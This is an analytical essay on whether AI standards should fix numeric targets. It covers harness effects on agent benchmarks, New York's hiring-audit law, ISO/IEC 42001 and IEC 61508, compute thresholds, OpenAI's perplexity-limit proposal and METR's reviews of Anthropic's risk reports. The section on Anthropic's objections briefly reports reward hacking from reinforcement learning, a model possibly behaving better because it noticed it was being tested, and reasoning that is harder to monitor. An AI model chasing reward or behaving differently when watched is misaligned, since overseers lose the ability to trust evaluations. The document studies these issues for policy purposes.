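An agent needs a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and passes the tools' results back to it. Changing the harness can change the score a lot. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software. The model solved 45.9 percent of the tasks with a standardised harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

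Even the same harness can produce very different scores depending on how testers connect it to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports that one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with the full adapter, so the lower score mostly reflected the connection.

Some of the reported differences are partly chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models on the same 15 customer service tasks under several harnesses. Changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267, or 4 tasks. But another model's score moved from 0.733 to 0.867, or 2 tasks, between two runs with nothing changed. Fifteen tasks are too few to measure precisely how much of a difference comes from the harness.

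Larger tests have found that the harness has a much smaller effect. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested nine models at organising scattered information. For seven of them, changing the harness moved the score by at most 2.3 points, while the models' average scores spanned 27.2 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32 percent of the variation in whether an agent succeeded, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent.

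These results are good evidence that agent scores can be meaningful without a common harness. But the 0.3 percent explained by the harness is less reassuring than it looks, because the model explained only nine times as much. One of the three models also did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse with one harness than with the other two, so an average over models is a poor guide to how much the harness affects the one a company is about to release.

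These studies probably disagree largely because they used different benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) examined whether different harnesses rank the same models in a similar order. On its measure of agreement, where higher values mean more similar rankings, CORE-Bench Hard scored 0.852 and OnlineMind2Web only 0.151. The OnlineMind2Web figure is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.577. Still, a standards committee could not safely assume that if the choice of harness makes little difference on one benchmark, it will make little difference on another.

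*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the safety of six models with 300 items per condition and found that the effect of the software around the model depended on the benchmark. If a developer tests a model on its own and then sells it inside an agent, the safety results may therefore not apply to the agent.

Testers also choose how many attempts a model gets. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each task on each attempt. It scores 50 percent with one attempt per task, but 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5³) if the tester counts a task as solved when any of three attempts succeeds. The single-attempt score suits a customer who will use whatever answer comes back, while the three-attempt score suits someone who can check the answers and keep the best, which includes many attackers.

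### New York's law with a measure and no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144 fixes a measure but leaves the target value open, so acceptance can be examined separately from the choice of measure. The law, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

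The measure is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. (For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.)

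Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a hiring method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 does not adopt this or any other limit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply. DCWP also set no requirements for artificial test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". ISO/IEC have given similar reasons for leaving measures and target values to each organisation.

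For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, and the researchers counted 18 audit reports after checks. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tool. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An employer that gives a tool's score less weight in its decisions might not need an audit, even if another employer using the same tool does.

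Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues, who collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, found that 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The findings are compatible because the 53 percent is a share of audits, and an audit with 20 ratios counts towards it if a single one is low. The later collection was also larger and included audits that vendors had posted.

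Published audits probably show better results than unpublished ones. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer took down a report that contained ratios below 0.8. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a poor result and keep using the tool, but the published result might help someone sue under another law.

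Some auditors gave their own verdicts. One rated results green, yellow or red on a dashboard, and every result for the tool was green. Another declared that tools had "passed" various standards, sometimes when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Whether the word "passed" appeared on an employer's website therefore depended on which auditor the employer had hired. Employers did not have to publish a limit or say what they did after the audit, so the results they would have accepted are unknown.

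### Disagreements about a measure that the law had fixed

Auditors calculate the impact ratio by dividing by the highest rate, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1. Gerchick and colleagues attribute this mainly to different views about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The choice of comparison group can affect whether a tool appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. Suppose a tool selects 60 percent of group A, 50 percent of group B and 42 percent of group C. The written definition compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, so group C's ratio is 0.42/0.60, or 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold. An auditor who compares every group with group B instead gets 1.2 for group A and 0.84 for group C, both above the threshold.

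Missing data cause a larger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x applicants are unknown, the group's selection rate lies between

selected / (known applicants + x) and (selected + x) / (known applicants + x).

In the example with 100 women, of whom the tool selected 40, suppose that the sex of another 20 applicants is unknown. The women's selection rate could then range from 40/120 to 60/120, or 0.33 to 0.5. With the men's rate still at 0.5, the impact ratio could range from 0.67 to 1. Across the audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, and the figure falls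 to 28 percent if the unknown applicants resemble the known ones. Even so, a reader needs to know how many applicants an audit left out to judge how reliable a reported ratio of 0.8 is.

The data also varied. Auditors used records of real applicants in 75 percent of the reports and test data in 16 percent, and the source was unclear in the rest. In one case, an auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't reveal much about how a real tool treats people. The city's rules fixed the formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they leave the auditor to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

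Official checks of the same audits also disagreed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of how the city enforces that law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75 percent never reached DCWP.

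The gap between 1 and 17 is a poor result for auditability, but vague rules may not be the main cause. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so a more careful first review might have found many of the same problems. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that by November 2026 the agency also had more staff and money and a new data analysis division.

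### The missing study of ISO/IEC 42001

No published study appears to compare the measures or objectives of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001. These probably differ, given the evidence from benchmarks and from New York, but nobody has shown by how much.

A useful study would compare organisations that do similar things, such as 30 suppliers of hiring software, because differences between a hospital and a bank would prove little. The researchers would draw the suppliers at random from certification bodies' records and collect each one's certificate scope, statement of applicability, risk criteria and AI objectives. They would also collect each supplier's measures, written measurement procedures and target values, including earlier versions. Two people would classify the documents separately and report how often they agreed. The classifications would show whether the suppliers measure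 the same things.

To find out whether suppliers measure the same thing in the same way, researchers could give them all the same hiring system and applications, and have each supplier apply its own procedure. They could then show every supplier the same results and ask whether it would release the system. Most of the documents describing these procedures are confidential, so the suppliers would have to consent, and those with the most careful procedures might be the most willing.

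The study would also need to include similar suppliers without a certificate. Otherwise, if the certified suppliers' measurements agreed, the reason might be that they had all bought the same testing software.

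## Whether a standard should fix the numbers

If a study found that suppliers of hiring software accept very different error rates, a standards committee could end the differences by setting a single rate in the standard. ISO/IEC have declined to fix target values for software quality since 1991, and some of their reasons apply even more strongly to AI.

### The case for leaving values open

One reason for a standard not to fix the numbers is that the right value depends on the use. The same language model may help a pupil with homework and move money between a company's accounts. One wrong answer in a hundred is tolerable for homework but disastrous for payments, so no single limit on errors would suit both uses.

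To fix the numbers, a committee also needs a good measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, reports that the abilities models need for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a committee fixes a poor measure, everyone has to use it, including developers who have found a better one.

Fixed numbers become outdated, and international standards are revised slowly. The current edition of ISO/IEC 25023 dates from 2016, and an accuracy limit set for language software then would be useless today.

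Another argument against fixing the numbers is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Suppose a standard required hiring software to find at least 95 percent of suitable applicants. If 200 of 1,000 applicants are suitable, a supplier could comply by picking 190 of them along with 700 unsuitable ones, and the employer would have to interview 890 people. A firm that noticed this problem could change its own target the next day, but it would have to wait for a committee to revise a target set by a standard.

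### The case for fixing them

Buyers and regulators can't compare targets they never see, which gives suppliers less reason to set strict ones. Suppose a supplier could spend €300,000 on better data and reduce the share of suitable applicants its system wrongly rejects from 15 to 5 percent. Applicants would get much of the benefit, but they are not the supplier's customers. Employers might pay more for the better system if they could recognise it, but both versions would meet the supplier's own target and could earn the same certificate. A supplier that spent the money would have higher costs and perhaps no more sales, so even a well-meaning one might settle for 15 percent.

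Frontier developers face similar pressure. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. It has an interest in rules that bind its competitors, but a developer will also accept a strict limit more readily if its competitors have to meet it too.

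Nobody knows how often firms set lax targets, because most targets are confidential. Some firms have good reasons to be strict, such as the risk of a lawsuit or a large customer that writes its own limits into the contract. These pressures do little to protect a rejected applicant who never learns that the software made a mistake.

Some reasons for leaving values open are stronger than others. A committee can deal with outdated values by scheduling a revision. It can make gaming harder by pairing measures, for example by also requiring that most of the applicants a system picks are suitable. Differences in use are a serious obstacle for a general-purpose model, but much less so for single-purpose software. Immature measurement is the hardest problem, because a limit can't protect anyone unless people can tell whether a product meets it.

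### The failure rates in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system doing the right thing when it has to, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for dangerous failures, meaning failures that stop the safety function from working when someone needs it. The ranges in the 2010 edition are:

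| Level | Functions needed at most once a year: probability of failure per demand | Functions needed more often or continuously: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Two firms that specify SIL 3 for the same kind of function therefore mean the same range of failure rates, whereas firms that specified "fault tolerance" under ISO/IEC 9126 could each use a different measure and target value.

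However, the level a function needs depends on how much risk is tolerable, and IEC does not fix that. Suppose the pressure in the tank gets too high once every ten years, and the tank explodes if the valve stays open. A firm that tolerates one explosion in 10,000 years needs a valve that fails less than once in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 3. A firm that tolerates one explosion in 1,000 years needs only SIL 2. Firms can disagree about the tolerable risk unless a regulator or an industry body sets it for them.

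### What testing can show

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini raised a more basic objection to very low target failure rates for software. They argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets them.

If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose a test of t hours ends without a failure. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which so clean a test would have had only a 5 percent chance:

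e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/t ≈ 3/t

To show a rate below one failure in 100 million hours, the upper limit of SIL 4, testers need about 300 million hours without a failure. That would take one copy of the software about 34,000 years, or 1,000 copies running in parallel about 34 years. If one failure occurs, testers need about 470 million hours in total, with no second failure. If the developer changes the software, the hours already completed no longer strictly count. For the upper limit of SIL 1, testers need only 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in about four months.

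Littlewood and Strigini thought other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with earlier products and mathematical proof, was useful but not strong enough to close so large a gap. They also showed that if software has run for t hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will survive another t hours is only about even.

IEC 61508 partly avoids the problem by treating software faults as design errors, unlike the random breakdowns of hardware. For each level, it recommends techniques for developing and checking the software, but it does not require anyone to demonstrate the failure rate by testing. Although the standard sets precise failure rates, its software requirements are mostly about process, so a claim of "SIL 4 software" is largely a claim about how a team worked.

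The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate p comes from (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3 percent, so a model that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

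The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 1,000 tests consist of 10 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the model passes either all the wordings of a situation or none of them. The testers then have only 10 independent results, and the upper bound is 26 percent. Even with independent tests, the bound holds only for cases like those tested, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for requests the testers didn't think of.

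Failure rates of a few percent are much easier to test. For a limit like xAI's 1 in 20, 59 independent tests without a failure are enough. A committee could reasonably fix a limit of that size, but it should not require an AI system to fail no more than once in 100 million hours unless it can name evidence other than testing that would support a claim to meet that limit.

### Training computation as a trigger for duties

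Lawmakers have already fixed one kind of number for AI, a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have capabilities that pose systemic risk.

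These thresholds trigger duties and do not mark acceptable risk, so which side of 10²⁶ a model falls on does not show whether it is safe. Computation is useful as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and two people with the same records should get roughly the same figure. However, it is only a proxy for what a model can do.

Training computation has become a weaker proxy for a model's capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict large amounts of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training computation when the EU drafted the AI Act, and more pretraining computation usually meant a more capable model. Developers now rely much more on the later stages and on synthetic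 data, which the rules often leave out of the count.

Counting everything would not solve the problem. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this count includes reinforcement learning. A reply in the same discussion notes that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of them. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same computation.

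Anthropic had supported the threshold in SB 53 as a starting point. By June 2026, about nine months after the bill became law, it was proposing a lower threshold of 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. The change in Anthropic's position is good evidence that fixed numbers go out of date quickly in AI. But Anthropic responded by proposing another number, along with attention to what models can do and how fast AI speeds up research.

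### OpenAI's proposal for a limit on perplexity

Perplexity is a score for how well a language model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To score it, a tester looks up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity = e^L

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. If a model gives "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, the log-perplexity, L, is about 1.46. The perplexity is about 4.3, as if the model were choosing each time among 4.3 equally likely words. Better predictions give lower scores. L is also called the pretraining loss because developers measure it on the model that comes out of pretraining.

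In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. He wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them.

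A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea. As Constantin notes, they did not set a penalty, propose a value for the first limit or choose anyone to check compliance, so OpenAI has proposed a measure but not yet a number. Once a model reached the limit, its developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. A model that had not reached the limit would not necessarily be safe.

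Loss has advantages over ordinary benchmarks. It reflects a broad range of abilities, it doesn't max out as easily, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning adds further abilities. Developers can also use it to detect changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

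### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. 机器之心's Chinese report on the exchange, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes these drawbacks in detail.

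Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

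A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone, though Pachocki also asked for other measurements.

Such a limit might still achieve something. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the most capable open models. If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over reliably, because developers would put more effort into everything the limit left out.

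Kaplan also expects developers to game the measure. They would have to keep their loss above the limit, so they would have a reason to make their models look worse at predicting text. They could do this without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining works. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. Developers would lose little by getting a worse score, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss.

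Kaplan thinks a capability index is harder to game, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. But a developer could also lower its score by testing the model with poor software or unhelpful instructions. Even Anthropic's own comparison used different settings, according to 机器之心, which reports that it tested Claude models with its best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones. A limit based on capability would also need a common measurement procedure.

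The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In automated audits of four Claude models, the ones with stronger pretraining behaved better. The misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the weakest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the strongest.

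These figures are weak evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. They cover only four models from one developer, and Fable 5.2, which showed the most awareness of being tested, may have behaved better for that reason. Kaplan also accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. It is therefore still unclear whether a cap on pretraining would make models more or less safe.

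The two companies' own figures are also hard to compare. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.237 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's model predicts text three times as well, because OpenAI took its test text from its own codebase. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that scores also vary with the data and with how a developer divides text into tokens. For example, if two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, the one that splits it into 100 tokens averages 1.0 per token and the one that splits it into 125 averages 0.8.

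Ivanov corrected for this difference in tokens, so that problem can be solved. But developers would also need to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training. Until they do, they share a measure's name and formula but not a procedure for measuring it, much like the users of ISO/IEC 9126.

### Designs between open and fixed

A standard can fix some of the numbers and leave others open. Suppose three suppliers sell hiring software that wrongly rejects 4, 12 and 22 percent of suitable applicants, and have set their own limits at 5, 15 and 25 percent. The table shows how they would fare under five designs for the standard. The limits are invented, and we assume that no employer reviews the rejections.

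| Design | Supplier A (4%) | Supplier B (12%) | Supplier C (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplier sets its own limit | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Common measure, published results, own limits | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Common minimum: at most 20% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Limits by risk class: 10% without human review, 20% with it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Benchmark: the worst third of the market fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

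Fixing only the measure changes none of the verdicts, but it lets employers see that C rejects more than five times as many suitable applicants as A. New York's Local Law 144 takes this approach. So does Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its computing power. This approach suits subjects where nobody yet knows what a good value is, but it relies on someone reading the results and acting on them.

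A common minimum removes the worst products and lets a cautious supplier set a stricter limit. But suppliers may treat the minimum as good enough. If buyers check only whether a product passes, A has little reason to stay at 4 percent.

Setting limits by sector or risk class, as IEC 61508 does, answers much of the objection that harm depends on use. But suppliers then have a reason to argue for a class with looser limits. B could pass by having its customers assign someone to review rejections, even if that person approves nearly all of them after a few seconds each. The committee would have to define "review" as carefully as it defines the error rate.

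With a benchmark, which SIG used for maintainability, the committee does not have to guess what the market can achieve. But whether a supplier passes then depends on the rest of the market, as SIG's star ratings do. If the three suppliers improve to 2, 5 and 9 percent, C still fails, although it now does better than B did before.

Any fixed limit also needs a rule about uncertainty. Suppose a fourth supplier tests its system on 200 suitable applicants and wrongly rejects 36, or 18 percent. That is below the common limit of 20 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 23 percent. With 2,000 suitable applicants and the same 18 percent, the bound would be about 19.5 percent. If a committee fixes the limit but not the number of test cases, or doesn't specify whether the measured rate or the upper bound must meet the limit, suppliers and auditors still have to decide whether the system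 passes.

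## What an auditor needs before a self-set target can be checked

Suppose the supplier whose system wrongly rejected 18 percent of suitable applicants had set its own limit at 20 percent and hired an auditor. The auditor could check whether the supplier really has this target, whether its system meets it, and whether 20 percent is good enough. The last two are separate questions, because a supplier can miss a strict target or meet a lax one.

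A dated document shows that the target exists. To find out whether the system meets it, the auditor needs the test results and some reason to trust the test. To judge whether the target is good enough, the auditor needs information that isn't in the supplier's files, such as how much a wrong rejection harms an applicant and how often human recruiters make the same mistake. That judgement also depends partly on values, and skill in checking records gives the auditor no special authority on those.

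### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate answers

Certification bodies follow two standards when they audit an AI management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015) gives the general rules for auditing any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), adds rules for AI.

In *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, Tamura (2025) describes how Schellman, an American audit firm, usually conducts an audit. The auditors first spend one or two days reviewing documents, including the scope, the policies, the risk assessment methods and the statement of applicability. Typically 4 to 12 weeks later, they spend another three to nine days or more checking whether the organisation does what its documents describe. The certificate is valid for three years. Auditors return every year for a shorter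 visit, when they often check only a sample of the controls.

This process answers the first question well, because an organisation without risk criteria or AI objectives would have to write some before it could get a certificate.

A certification audit only partly shows whether an organisation met its own target. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors look at how the organisation monitors its performance against its main objectives, and they judge whether its management system gives it a reasonable prospect of achieving them. They don't have to measure the AI system themselves. If a firm's hiring software exceeded the firm's 5 percent limit, the firm could keep its certificate if it noticed, recorded and acted on the failure. This is fair, because a firm that catches its own failures is better run than one that doesn't check for them.

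On the third question, neither standard gives auditors a value to compare the target with. A good auditor will ask how the firm arrived at 5 percent and may object if the firm ignored its own risk assessment. If the firm's reasoning is consistent, though, the auditor has little basis for demanding 3 percent.

ISO/IEC's competence rules require each auditor to have at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that covers this kind of audit. The team as a whole must know the client's technology and business, and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the part of the management system that failed. An auditor could meet all these requirements without ever having tested a model. Such an auditor can confirm that the firm ran a test, but may not notice that the applications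 in it were unusually easy to sort.

The base time for an audit depends on the number of staff who work on AI. According to NSAI, Ireland's standards authority and a certification body, auditors then adjust it by percentages for factors such as regulated sectors, complex systems and sensitive uses. A five-person firm whose software sorts millions of applications therefore starts with a low base time, however much harm the software could do.

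Under ISO/IEC 42006, the auditor decides how much access is enough. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client has to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the body decides that it can't audit the system adequately without this material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. The rule helps readers of the certificate less than it helps the auditor, because the certificate doesn't have to list the material the client withheld.

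The certificate must name the version of the statement of applicability and state that it does not authorise anyone to label products, processes or services. It need not include target values or test results.

### Whether certified firms perform better

Customers might not mind these gaps if certified firms performed better anyway. There is no such evidence yet for ISO/IEC 42001, but researchers have spent decades studying ISO 9001 on quality and ISO 14001 on the environment, two older management system standards that let firms set their own objectives.

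*The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) compared certified manufacturers with uncertified ones in the same industry that had been similar in size or profitability. The certified firms' financial results improved more after certification, although the size and timing of the effect depended on the choice of comparison group. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a similar design, with a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

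Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. They report in *Covenants with Weak Swords* that facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

The main problem with such studies is that better-run firms may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose 100 well-run firms have two accidents a year each, and 100 badly run firms have six. If 80 of the well-run firms and 20 of the others get certificates, certified firms will average 2.8 accidents and uncertified firms 5.2, even if certification changed nothing. Matching firms on their size and past results removes some of this difference, and Potoski and Prakash also accounted for past emissions and compliance. But researchers can't match firms on everything. For example, an ambitious new manager might both seek a certificate and cut emissions.

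The results are still moderately good evidence that firms with these certificates tend to perform better, but they don't show that the auditors had identified firms with adequate targets. They are also hard to apply to AI, because Potoski and Prakash could use emissions data that American facilities already had to report to the government. Nobody collects comparable data on the applicants that hiring systems wrongly reject, so a researcher would have trouble finding out whether firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate wrongly reject fewer people.

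### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The same three questions apply to frontier safety frameworks, and for one threshold an outside organisation had months of access to the evidence. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Reaching it requires the company to strengthen its safeguards, but the threshold does not mark an acceptable level of risk.

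Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the wording. Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it should "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, meaning as much progress in one year as the baseline pace would bring in two. Three further points apply to the doubling:

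- Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that AI doing research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- It must seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration.

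This threshold contains a number, unlike Anthropic's biological ones, but the number is a ratio:

Acceleration = current rate of progress / baseline rate of progress

If a capability index had been rising by 10 points a year and rises by 20 this year, it has accelerated by a factor of 2. Measured against its best earlier stretch, when it rose by 14 points a year, the factor is only about 1.4. The result therefore depends on the index and the baseline years.

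Staff productivity would give a far higher figure. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The policy warns against confusing this speedup with a doubling of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows why productivity and progress can differ so much. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the confidential evidence.

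Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster than before, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Research on algorithms itself needs both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

research output ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

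Doubling or tripling the output with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times as much. She stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Her estimate also bears on whether the threshold is good enough. If she is right, researchers will already be working about ten times as fast when Anthropic reaches a doubling. Someone could reasonably argue that extra safeguards should start well before that. Anthropic could reply that its existing ones are sufficient until then, and no outside body has the job of deciding who is right.

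### METR's criticism of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that apply its policy to its current models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The report also relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this material through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

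Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes the updated threshold, which the company had reworded in July. Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version of the report. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic nevertheless added in that version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

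METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it implied a clear gap when the difference was much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. The two groups had much the same evidence and came to similar views, but neither could be sure, because the models were too close to the threshold and the measure was too imprecise.

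### What METR could check in November

The larger of METR's two reviews covered the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected.

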